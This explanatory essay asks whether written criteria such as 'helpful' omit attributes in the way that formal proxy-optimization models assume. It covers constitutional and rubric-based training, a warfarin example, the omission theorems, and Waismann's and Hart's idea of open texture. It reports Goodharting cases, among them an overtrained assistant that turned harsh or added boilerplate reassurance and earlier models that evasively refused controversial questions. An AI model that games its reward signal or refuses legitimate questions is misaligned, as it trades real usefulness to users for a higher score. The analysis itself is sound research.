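# Natural-language criteria and the problem of omitted attributes: does "helpful" or "harmless" act as a closed list?

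## How does a written goal become a score that a system is trained to raise?

A natural-language criterion is a standard stated in ordinary words, such as "choose the more harmless response". Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now train those models against such criteria. Much of the training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, some procedure gives the answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. To get a reward from a written criterion, developers often use a second language model, which reads the criterion and scores the answer against it.

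An older worry about rewards of any kind is that they leave out part of what people want, and that hard training then damages whatever they leave out. Researchers made this worry precise in models where the goal is a formula over a fixed list of quantities. A written goal is not obviously such a list, so whether the worry carries over depends a good deal on how the writing becomes a score.

### A feed ranked by clicks

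*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a company that ranks posts for its users. The designers care about four features of the outcome, called attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The formal model represents each attribute as one coordinate of a vector, so four numbers describe a state of the feed. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, and the designers settle for revenue and engagement quality. These two make up the proxy, the measure a system is trained to raise in place of what people actually want. Diversity and well-being are omitted attributes because the proxy's value does not depend on them.

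Optimization is the search for whatever raises the proxy. Suppose, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do, that the feed's true value is the sum of the four numbers and that limited attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The best possible feed then has 5 of everything, for a total of 20. A ranking system that maximizes the proxy ends up with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. Compared with the best feed, this one has a higher proxy score (about 14 instead of 10), but its true value is almost a third lower.

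This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. The omission argument is narrower and stronger: strongly optimizing a proxy that omits some attributes pushes those attributes to their worst values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove versions of this claim from explicit assumptions about the constraints and the proxy.

### Training on a judge's comparisons

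Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers first had people judge answers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers largely let the crowdworkers use their own intuitions to define "helpfulness". They told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

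Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, handed part of this job to a judge model, a language model that scores or compares outputs against a criterion. They wrote a constitution for it, which is a written set of principles that guides a judge model or a trained model. Theirs was short and, by their own account, fairly ad hoc. A preliminary stage used sixteen principles to make an existing assistant criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers, and the researchers trained a model on the rewrites. Reinforcement learning came next, with a second set of sixteen:

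1. The assistant writes two responses to the same prompt.
2. The judge model receives the conversation, both responses marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random. One of the sixteen asks which response is less harmful and tells the judge to prefer what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The researchers read off the probabilities that the judge assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" and store them as the label. A label can therefore record a narrow preference, say 0.6 against 0.4, as well as a confident one.
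4. They train a preference model on these labels. It takes a single response in its conversation and returns a single number, fitted so that the better response of a pair tends to get the higher one.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to raise that number.

The judge supplied 182,831 comparisons, all about harmlessness. Bai and colleagues kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and mixed the two sets. A one-point lead in the preference model's score corresponds to winning about 73 percent of comparisons, according to the conversion formulas in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

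In the last step, the assistant is trained to raise the preference model's score, without direct use of the principle or the judge. The preference model generalizes from a large number of the judge's verdicts and isn't given the principles, so the judge's interpretation of "harmful" affects the assistant only as far as those verdicts reflect it. Bai and colleagues ran into a problem at this stage, which they called Goodharting. When they trained for too long, the assistant became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance to most of its replies to such questions, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

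In January 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution, a list of standalone principles, with a long document that explains its reasons. Its Claude models use the new constitution to generate several kinds of training data, still including rankings of possible responses. The company also trains directly on documents and conversations that express the constitution, and it reports that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than training on examples of the behaviour alone. The constitution is now used for more than instructing a judge, but ranking responses is still the step where its words most plainly become a training signal.

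### Training on a rubric

The other common route adapts the rubrics teachers use for marking. A rubric is a list of separate criteria, usually weighted, for checking one output. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where rubrics were meant to turn a marker's implicit sense of quality into explicit standards that another marker could reproduce. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes a rubric, which usually applies to a single prompt, from a constitution, which applies to every prompt.

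Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the procedure in its plainest form. For each of roughly 20,000 medical questions, and as many scientific ones, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes a rubric, about seven or eight items long on average. The model in training then writes sixteen answers to the question. A judge model decides for every answer and every item whether the answer meets the item, yes or no. If c_j is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and w_j is the weight of item j, the reward is

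r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

which is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies. The training algorithm makes answers that beat the average of their group of sixteen more likely. There is no preference model in between, and the judge scores fresh answers for as long as training lasts.

Itemized scoring means judging each criterion separately and adding up the verdicts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the judge one criterion at a time and lets it answer yes, part or no. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the judge the whole rubric at once and has it return a binary verdict for each item. This difference may affect how accurate the verdicts are, but either way the sum includes only what the items mention.

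In holistic scoring, the judge gives one overall verdict, whether or not it sees a list of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues tested both versions. In one, the judge read the rubric and rated from 1 to 10 how well the answer satisfied the items taken together. In the other, it saw only the question and the answer and rated "overall quality". The comparisons in *Constitutional AI* are also holistic, because the judge applies a principle to two whole responses and returns one preference.

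### Two medicines, scored twice

An invented case shows the effect of the choice of scoring. Someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, writes to an assistant: "Can I take ibuprofen with my warfarin? I fell yesterday and my back is sore." Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. A rubric writer who reads the message as a question about mixing medicines might write the five items below.

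Answer A explains the interaction in textbook order and never mentions the fall. Answer B tells the person not to take the ibuprofen unless their doctor agrees, because of the bleeding risk, and suggests paracetamol (acetaminophen) instead. It then says that people on warfarin can bleed internally after a fall, so the person should get checked today, or go to an emergency department at once if they hit their head.

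| Checklist item | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | yes | yes |
| Advises against combining them without a doctor's agreement | yes | yes |
| Names a safer painkiller | yes | yes |
| Lists two warning signs of bleeding | yes | no |
| Explains how ibuprofen adds to the risk | yes | no |
| Score with equal weights | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Training on this score favours A, and no set of positive weights can put B ahead, because A meets every item and no item covers what makes B the better answer. For example, if the first two items count 1.0, the next two 0.7 and the last 0.3 (the values Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important and optional items), B rises to 0.73 and A stays at 1.0. The score also does not fall when an answer gets worse in a way that no item covers. If A added the false and dangerous claim that paracetamol is safe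 in any amount, all five verdicts would stand as the items are worded.

Real rubrics have similar gaps. Gunjal and colleagues print one for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. Its seven items cover the formula, the dose, the calculation, the patient's data and the danger of overcorrecting. None concerns the cause of the acidosis, so an answer that raised it would get no points for that. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) has a smaller example, a rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide. It gives points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, but a remark on whether that reaction is specific to carbon dioxide would get none, however useful the reader might find it.

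Suppose we now give a judge both answers about the medicines and ask, "Which answer is more helpful?" The judge reads about the fall and sees the tone and length of each answer, as well as the false sentence about paracetamol if someone has added it. Any of these can affect its choice. If the judge prefers B with probability 0.8, a preference model that fits this label exactly will score B about 1.4 points above A. Training on that score then favours B, the answer that deals with the fall.

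The single verdict also has gaps, though they are harder to find. The label doesn't show whether B won because of how it handled the fall or because of its friendlier tone. The comparison also reflects only differences between the two answers, so if both had ignored the fall, this pair would have taught the preference model nothing about falls. And the judge has to know that a fall matters more to someone on warfarin. The crowdworkers who preferred replies with dead links had an open-ended instruction and plenty of common sense, but most of them probably hadn't clicked on the links.

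### Does the single word leave things out in the same way?

Criteria can leave room for attributes they do not name whether they are long or short, a list or a document. The constitution of 2022 was a list, and several of its entries used words as broad as "ethical" and "wise". Gunjal and colleagues also tested a rubric that applied the same four generic items to every question. One item requires the answer to be "genuinely helpful for their situation", and adding it to the checklist for the medicines question would let a grader take the fall into account. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* instead breaks "helpfulness" down into considerations, among them the person's immediate desires, final goals and wellbeing. But it introduces them as "some things" to attend to, and one of them, "background desiderata", covers standards that people might not mention even if asked about their goals.

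With the five-item checklist, the score depends only on the five verdicts, so two answers with the same verdicts receive the same score even if they differ in other ways. The checklist omits any attribute that can change without changing a verdict, and a reader can usually find such attributes by going through the items. With "Which answer is more helpful?", the verdict depends on the whole conversation, the full text of both answers, and how the judge works, which nobody can learn from reading the question. The question therefore does not appear to omit any attribute.

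An attribute might still drop out of the score, either because the word in the criterion doesn't cover it or because the judge, or the preference model trained on the judge's verdicts, fails to respond to it. Bai and colleagues had met the first problem with "harmless". In their earlier work, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions at all. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is harmless in most settings, and "harmless" doesn't cover usefulness. It is less clear whether the same reply is harmless to someone on warfarin who is about to take ibuprofen.

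The question is whether, for a criterion such as "more helpful", people care about some attribute that has no effect on the final score. For the five-item checklist the answer is clearly yes, and the fall is one such attribute. For "helpful", the word alone is not enough to tell. It may stand for a long but fixed list of attributes that the judge applies in every comparison, in which case the argument about the feed still applies, with more coordinates. Or its application to some new case may be unsettled until the case arises, which philosophers call open texture, and then it is hard to say what the omitted coordinates would be coordinates of.

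## What do the models of omitted attributes prove, and from which assumptions?

The formal models avoid this difficulty by assuming a finite list of everything people care about. The proofs concern what optimization does to the attributes on that list that a proxy omits. The main proofs are short enough that a reader can see where each assumption is used.

### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world with L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute. A utility function U(s) gives the overall value of a state to the person whose goals are at stake. U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any one attribute is better if the others stay the same.

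The world can't have unlimited amounts of everything, so every state has to satisfy a shared constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. One can think of C as the resources a state uses minus those available. Each attribute i also has a lower bound b_i, the worst value it can take. A state is feasible if it satisfies the constraint and all the bounds.

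The person can't write down U and instead gives a robot a proxy Ũ, which depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L) and is continuous and strictly increasing in those J. The robot starts from some initial state and moves the world through feasible states, along a continuous path that the model doesn't specify, until the proxy reaches or approaches its highest feasible value.

### Where an omitted attribute ends up

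Theorem 1 concerns the end of the path. If the path converges to a state s*, then every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof works by a small exchange:

1. Suppose the path converges to s* and some omitted attribute k is still above its bound b_k.
2. Lower attribute k by a small amount ε that keeps it above b_k. The proxy doesn't depend on k, so its value stays the same.
3. C is strictly increasing in k, so the new state uses fewer resources than s*, and C is now below zero.
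4. C is continuous, so there is room to raise some attribute j that the proxy does include by a small amount δ.
5. The proxy is strictly increasing in j, so its value is now higher than at s*. But then s* did not maximize the proxy, and the optimization could not have ended there.

The ranked feed, where the squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100, shows this in numbers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say only that the feed begins with a chronological or random ranking, high in diversity and well-being. Suppose that it starts at (1, 2, 6, 7) and that no attribute can fall below zero. The squares add up to 90, so the start is feasible, and its utility is 16. One path the robot could take is this:

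| Revenue, engagement quality | Diversity, well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 6, 7 | 3.00 | 16.00 |
| 2.74, 2.74 | 6, 7 | 5.48 | 18.48 |
| 5, 5 | 4.60, 5.37 | 10.00 | 19.97 |
| 6.5, 6.5 | 2.56, 2.99 | 13.00 | 18.55 |
| 7, 7 | 0.92, 1.07 | 14.00 | 15.99 |
| 7.07, 7.07 | 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

On this path the robot at first raises utility a lot. It uses up the spare room in the budget, then trades away the feed's excess diversity and well-being, and comes very close to the best possible utility of 20. Further trades lower utility. When the proxy reaches 99 percent of its maximum, utility is back to about its starting level, and gaining the last 0.14 points of proxy lowers it by another 1.85 points. This final loss is so large because the budget counts squares, so the last unit of diversity takes up only one hundredth of the budget and giving it up frees very little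 for anything else.

The robot could also go in a straight line from the first row to the last. The proxy would rise steadily, but utility would fall from the start. Theorem 1 is only about the endpoint, which is the same for both routes.

The lower bounds of zero matter in this example. A sum of squares increases with an attribute only while the attribute is at or above zero. Below zero, lowering the attribute further increases the sum, which uses up room instead of freeing it. If diversity could go down to −5, the robot would still stop lowering it at 0, and step 3 of the proof would fail there.

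Theorem 1 alone does not prove harm. A feed that started at (2, 2, 3, 3), with a utility of 10, would end at a higher utility of 14.14, even though it lost all its diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the theorem unsurprising and add that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". Sometimes the best state has the omitted attribute at its minimum anyway, because raising it would use too many resources for the utility it adds.

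### When the loss has no limit

For a result about harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization u-costly if, once the proxy approaches its highest feasible value, true utility ends up at u or below. Theorem 2 has two halves, each of which implies the other:

- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every number u, every proxy of the kind described above and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that optimization is u-costly whenever b_k is below B.

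For any level of utility, however low, optimizing the proxy will reduce utility to that level or lower if the first half holds and the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

A set of points in finitely many dimensions is compact if it is closed (it contains its own boundary) and bounded (it doesn't extend forever in any direction). Because U and C are continuous, the set of states that the resources permit and that are worth at least u is always closed, so the condition only requires it to be bounded. This test doesn't use the lower bounds. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell put it loosely, a world pushed too far in any direction becomes either infeasible or undesirable.

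The condition fails when a trade between attributes stays worthwhile no matter how far it is taken. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, gives an example with two attributes, where x + y may be at most 5 and utility is x + 2y. Giving up a unit of x always makes room for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much. A robot told to raise only y therefore does no harm, whatever the lower bounds are.

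Compactness holds if diminishing returns eventually make trades between attributes unfavorable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses up. They prove that compactness follows if every attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and an extra unit of any attribute always uses up at least some fixed positive amount of resources.

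The proof that compactness leads to harm uses the exchange again. Among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy value, because a continuous function has a maximum on a compact set. If b_k is low enough to leave room, lowering an omitted attribute k in that state and raising an attribute j in the proxy gives a feasible state with a higher proxy value than any state worth at least u. An optimizer that keeps raising the proxy value will pass that maximum, and every state beyond it is worth less than u.

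Another of Neth's examples shows how much the lower bound matters. Utility is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. With a lower bound of zero on y, the robot ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Utility falls if the world started at (3, 3) and rises slightly if it started at (2, 2). If y could fall to −10, the robot would lower it that far to raise x from 4.25 to 4.32, and utility would end at about −5.7.

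Neth draws two objections to Theorem 2 from cases like these. First, the theorem establishes harm only where bounds are low, and they might not be. Second, the compactness assumption excludes any utility function that cannot fall below some number. For a low enough u, the set then contains every state that C permits, which makes it unbounded and so not compact. Yet the failure can still occur with such a function. If an increasing function maps x + y in the same example into the range between 0 and 1, the robot goes to the same corner and misses the same best state.

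Neth's own conditions are more modest. Under Minimal Balance, every feasible state that maximizes true utility has some omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy minimizes all the omitted attributes, so it can't reach the best state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximizing the proxy therefore leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This condition requires only that states can be ranked, which suits a goal such as helpfulness, because people can often say which of two answers is better but not by how much.

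Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The feed that starts at a utility of 16 does not satisfy this condition, since a feed with no well-being or one with no diversity can still reach 17.3 by dividing the available room among the other three attributes. The original feed still ends up worse than it began because the proxy omits both well-being and diversity.

### An older model of pay

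Economists had studied a similar problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the narrow basics on the tests. The paper also mentions a more direct distortion, in which a South Carolina teacher gave her students answers to questions on the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

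Their cleanest result concerns a contractor who remodels a home. The contractor gives attention t₁ to courtesy, care over details and helpful advice, and attention t₂ to finishing on time. The homeowner can measure only punctuality and offers a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α for measured punctuality. The contractor's personal cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. Because some work is pleasant, this cost falls until the total reaches a certain level, then rises. The job is worthless to the homeowner if t₁ is zero.

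Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus rate is α = 0, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable. With any positive bonus, an hour on punctuality earns extra money that an equally tiring hour on careful work does not. The contractor therefore puts all attention into punctuality, and t₁ falls to zero. With a fixed wage, the contractor still works up to the pleasant level and doesn't mind how the time is divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mixture.

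This is close to the exchange in Theorem 1, with attention as the shared resource and the bonus as the proxy. The remedy doesn't carry over so easily, because it relies on a worker who does some good work without a bonus and will follow a request, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot has no connection to the human's utility beyond the proxy. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a version for trained AI systems, in which the system puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation doesn't cover.

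### What each assumption does

The table lists the assumptions behind the omission argument. The step numbers refer to the proof of Theorem 1, and the last column marks where an assumption is doubtful for a natural-language criterion.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | In doubt for a criterion in words? |
|---|---|---|
| A finite, fixed list of attributes, complete by definition | Step 1 picks the omitted attribute k from this list | Yes, for a word such as "helpful" |
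| The proxy has exactly zero dependence on omitted attributes | Step 2: lowering k costs the proxy nothing | Yes under holistic scoring, no for a checklist |
| Monotonicity: the proxy and C always increase | Step 3 for C, step 5 for the proxy | Partly |
| Attributes compete for resources | Steps 3 and 4: less of k makes room for more of j | No, this depends on the task |
| Low bounds | Theorem 2 only, where the exchange needs room below | No, this depends on the stakes |
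| An unchanging proxy | Step 5 compares two states by the same Ũ | Only if someone revises the criterion or the judge |
| Optimization carried to the limit | Step 5: a state with a higher proxy value rules out s* | No, this depends on the training |

**Competition.** In the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research, Rohin Shah described the model's robot as taking the resources an omitted attribute was using and applying them elsewhere. This is easy to picture in a feed, where one post takes another's place on the screen, but less obvious in a written answer. In the case of the two medicines, a model could satisfy all five checklist items and still add two sentences about the fall. Those sentences compete with the items only if something limits the answer's length or the effort put into it.

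Attributes can also support each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a teacher for whom teaching basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach. This strengthens the case for rewarding test scores, because the reward also increases effort on higher-order thinking, which nobody measures. Training on the checklist could have a similar effect if it made a model read the user's message more carefully. The wording of the criterion does not determine which of these cases applies.

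The wording of a criterion also has little influence on how bad an omitted attribute can get. For someone on warfarin with an undetected bleed, the worst outcome is death, whether the judge had a checklist or a single question. The amount of optimization is likewise a choice about training. Neth points out that the theorems describe only the long run, and that predicting how soon the damage comes would require further assumptions about the path of optimization. In the feed example, a robot that stopped at a proxy value of 10 would have done almost as well as possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several works that discuss limiting optimization power to protect against badly specified objectives.

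One reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS complained that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work". The proof of Theorem 1 requires only C and the proxy to increase. Neth notes that true utility doesn't have to, so the theorem also covers a proxy that people don't value in itself and use only because it tends to accompany something they do value.

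A checklist with yes-or-no items doesn't fit this assumption well. Suppose a third answer about the medicines meets all five items and also deals with the fall. It gets the maximum score of 1.0, the same as Answer A. Replacing the advice about the fall with more about bleeding would not raise the score, so step 5 fails. The checklist gives the model no reason to mention the fall, and no reason to leave it out once all the items are met. The attribute is therefore unprotected, which is a weaker conclusion than the theorem's. The model would again have a reason to leave out the fall if the items were hard to meet together, or if the judge gave graded marks that could always go a little higher.

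Attributes named in ordinary words can violate the assumption that more is always better. Some reassurance improves an answer to a distressed person, but too much makes it worse, as Bai and colleagues found with their overtrained assistant. One can restore the assumption by treating "the right amount of reassurance" as the attribute, since moving closer to the right amount is always better. But then it is unclear whether an extra unit always uses up resources, as C requires, because the right amount may take less text.

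A judge whose weights and instructions stay fixed during training satisfies the assumption of an unchanging proxy, even if its instruction is as open as "choose the more helpful answer". The proxy changes only if someone changes the instruction or the judge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under further assumptions, a person who keeps choosing suitable new proxies can raise utility.

No verdict on the medicines checklist depends on the fall (zero dependence), so step 2 of the proof holds exactly. If a judge scores whole answers and favors one that deals with the fall, removing that advice lowers the score. The exchange then raises the overall score only if the gain elsewhere is larger than this loss, and the proof does not show whether it is.

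Losing step 2 does not make the proxy safe, however. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study tradeoff proxies, which increase in every attribute people care about but may weigh the attributes against each other differently than people do. Optimizing such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another, but some of those states may be bad. Cross and colleagues prove that, for a bounded set of feasible states, some tradeoff proxy brings utility down to η or below in the limit of optimization exactly when the frontier contains a state with utility η or less.

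Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and has learned to care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some proxy that rises with both is still highest where satisfaction is completely sacrificed. In the feed example, the frontier includes a state with 10 of revenue and none of anything else. Its utility is 10, so the worst tradeoff proxy does more damage than the proxy that ignored diversity and well-being. The result establishes that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say it doesn't give the probability that training will produce one. Their existence still shows that "the judge takes everything into account" doesn't by itself answer the worry about optimization, because a small weight on an attribute may not protect it.

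The exchange in Theorem 1 involves only two attributes, so it works as well with ten thousand attributes as with four, and the model can include others that matter, such as fairness. Theorem 2 relies more on the list of attributes being finite, because closed and bounded sets need not be compact in infinitely many dimensions. Neth also allows the true utility function to be arbitrarily complex, which answers the complaint that four numbers are too few to describe what people want from a feed.

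But the true list has to be complete before the optimization starts. The reviewers of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper raised two different doubts about this. One reviewer observed that people are not aware of all the attributes to which their utility is most sensitive. This is consistent with the model, since an attribute can be on the true list without anyone having written it down, and people usually omit an attribute because they are unaware of it. Another reviewer doubted whether human preferences fit "a stationary vector of reals" at all. This doubt is more serious for a criterion such as "helpful". If nothing yet determines whether some feature of a future answer counts towards its helpfulness, then the list has no entry for that feature, and step 1 has no attribute k to start from.

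## What is open texture, and why is it not the same as an incomplete list?

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave the classic account of how a word can leave a case unsettled. In his paper "Verifiability" (1945), he argued that no number of observations can conclusively prove a statement about a physical object, because people haven't defined the words in the statement for every situation that might arise. He was arguing against the theory that such a statement can be translated into statements about what someone would see, hear and feel, which would mean that enough observations could prove it conclusively.

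### Cats, gold and triangles

Suppose someone says there is a cat next door. You go and look, stroke the animal, and it purrs. Waismann asks what you should say if it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. You could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. English speakers have never had to choose, and nothing in their use of "cat" so far settles which is right.

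Gold looks like a harder case for Waismann, because chemists can define it precisely, for example by the lines in its spectrum. He imagines a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. He grants that such things don't happen, but it is enough for his argument that they might. People defined gold to tell it apart from other metals and alloys. The definition was good enough for that, but they never considered the other doubts that could arise.

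*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives a definition that fits these examples. A word P has open texture if there could be an object a such that neither the established use of P nor any fact about the world determines whether P applies to a. If some fact did determine whether P applies to a, people might not know the answer, but a would not be an example of open texture.

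Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which affects words such as "heap" and "pink". People apply these words inconsistently even to familiar things, and a more accurate rule can reduce the inconsistency. For example, Shapiro and Roberts suggest that we could agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. Such a rule can't remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the doubt will come from. Waismann described open texture as "something like possibility of vagueness" and concluded that the definition of an open-textured word is always open to correction.

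A word can have open texture without being vague in everyday use. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's dictionary entry on open texture, which uses the example of "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Now one woman can produce the egg, another can carry the child, and a third can bring it up. Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother, because the word isn't adapted to such a case. Speakers can settle on one answer, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". The older use of the word presupposed that these roles go together, and Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture can become evident when a presupposition like this fails.

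Ogleznev (2022) explains in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* that, for Waismann, we can't describe any real thing exhaustively, so we can't define the terms of a statement exhaustively or verify the statement conclusively. However much someone says about a chair, there is always more to add, and the addition might affect whether some word applies to it. By contrast, once we know the lengths of a triangle's three sides, any further statement about its shape either follows from them or contradicts them.

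In the omission models, as with Waismann's triangles, a complete description is possible. Four numbers completely describe a state of the ranked feed. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave community well-being out of the proxy, it is still one of those four numbers, so the proxy uses part of a complete list. The checklist for the medicines question is incomplete in the same way. Its writer overlooked the fall, but almost anyone who compared the two answers would agree that the checklist should have included it.

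If a word has open texture, there is no complete list of the cases it covers. Someone who defines "cat" without mentioning cats that return from the dead hasn't overlooked anything, because there is no fact about whether such an animal is a cat until people decide what to call it.

The word "incomplete" may itself be misleading. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (Bix, 1991) discusses an objection, going back to Wittgenstein, that if it makes no sense to speak of a complete set of rules for a concept, it makes no sense to call the concept incomplete either. Bix slightly prefers this way of talking but regards the dispute as one of philosophical style. The dispute is substantive for the omission argument, because an omitted attribute is by definition an entry on the complete list.

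A defender of the models can reasonably reply that the attributes in the vector are meant to describe only what people care about, not the whole world. There may be endless ways to describe a chair, but its buyer may care only about comfort, price and looks. The fact that descriptions are endless therefore does not refute the assumption of a finite list. Refuting it would also require showing that what people care about is unsettled.

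### Discovering an answer or deciding one

Waismann's gold example faces a different objection. Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, hold that "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples. On this view, scientists can find out whether the strange radiating substance is gold, and the answer was settled before they looked. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes the related criticism that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate what a word leaves undetermined (a semantic matter) from what its speakers can't know (an epistemic one).

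This objection is much weaker for "helpful", because nobody expects to find a hidden structure that all helpful answers share. Shapiro and Roberts also point out that people classify things for many purposes besides scientific ones. For example, it is correct for cooks to group tomatoes with lettuce and for biologists to group them with oranges.

Some mathematical terms have been less exact than "triangle". Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, gives the example of "polyhedron", which mathematicians used successfully for centuries without a rigorous definition. According to Euler's formula, the number of corners of a polyhedron, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame with bevelled sides gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Some people concluded the formula was false, and others that a picture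 frame was not really a polyhedron. According to Shapiro, nothing in earlier practice determined who was right. Mathematicians later adopted exact definitions that seem to leave no open texture, but Shapiro thinks there is no sharp answer to whether these captured what the word had meant before.

People can close an open-textured concept by deciding cases, and the history of the polyhedron suggests that they can learn a lot by doing so. Someone who replaced "helpful" with an exact list would also be deciding cases, so they could not defend the list merely by saying that the word had always contained those entries.

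### No vehicles in the park

Waismann compared language to law. He wrote that every legal system has gaps, which people usually notice and fill only when particular events reveal them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart borrowed Waismann's term "open texture" in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961).

Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars, buses and motorcycles plainly fall under it. Bicycles, roller skates and an electric toy car share some features with these plain cases but lack others, so there are reasons for and against calling them vehicles. Hart called the plain cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Deciding a doubtful case means asking whether it is similar enough to the plain ones in the respects that matter. The decision need not be arbitrary, but Hart considers it in effect a choice.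 Rules for interpreting rules can reduce the doubt but not remove it, because they also consist of general words that need interpretation.

In the same chapter, Hart compares two ways of teaching a standard. One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. Another takes off his own hat and tells his son to notice how one behaves. The second boy may wonder whether it matters which hand he uses, or whether he should put the hat under the seat. The first boy seems to avoid these questions because the rule specifies what counts. But in an unfamiliar case, Hart argues, the rule's words do little more than identify the plain case as an example, and the boy has to reason from it much as the second boy does.

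In training of the kind described in *Constitutional AI*, the judge model receives a principle in general words, while the preference model receives only a large number of example verdicts. If Hart is right, the principle gives the judge less of an advantage in unfamiliar cases than one might expect.

### A world with a finite number of features

Hart argues that legislators cannot write rules detailed enough to settle every case in advance. They could if the world were "characterized only by a finite number of features" and we knew all the ways in which those features could combine, but he says this is plainly not our world. If it were, applying a rule would never require a further choice.

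The world Hart imagines is close to that of the omission models, which have L attributes and a utility for every combination of values. Hart denies that our world both has a finite number of features and is one where people know every combination of them, so he does not quite deny that the number is finite. His reason is that human legislators can't foresee all the circumstances that the future may bring. This would be true even if the list of features were short, since forty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a trillion ways.

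Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can accept all of that, because their proofs require only that the utility function exists. The person in their model can't write it down either.

Hart says that anyone who makes rules has two handicaps, ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim. The second, unlike the first, conflicts with the model. A council that bans vehicles has decided that peace and quiet in the park are worth the loss of cars and motorcycles. It has not decided whether to give up some of the quiet for children who enjoy electric toy cars, because the question has never come up. When it does, the council can weigh the two interests and choose. That choice makes its aim more definite and incidentally settles what "vehicle" means in this rule.

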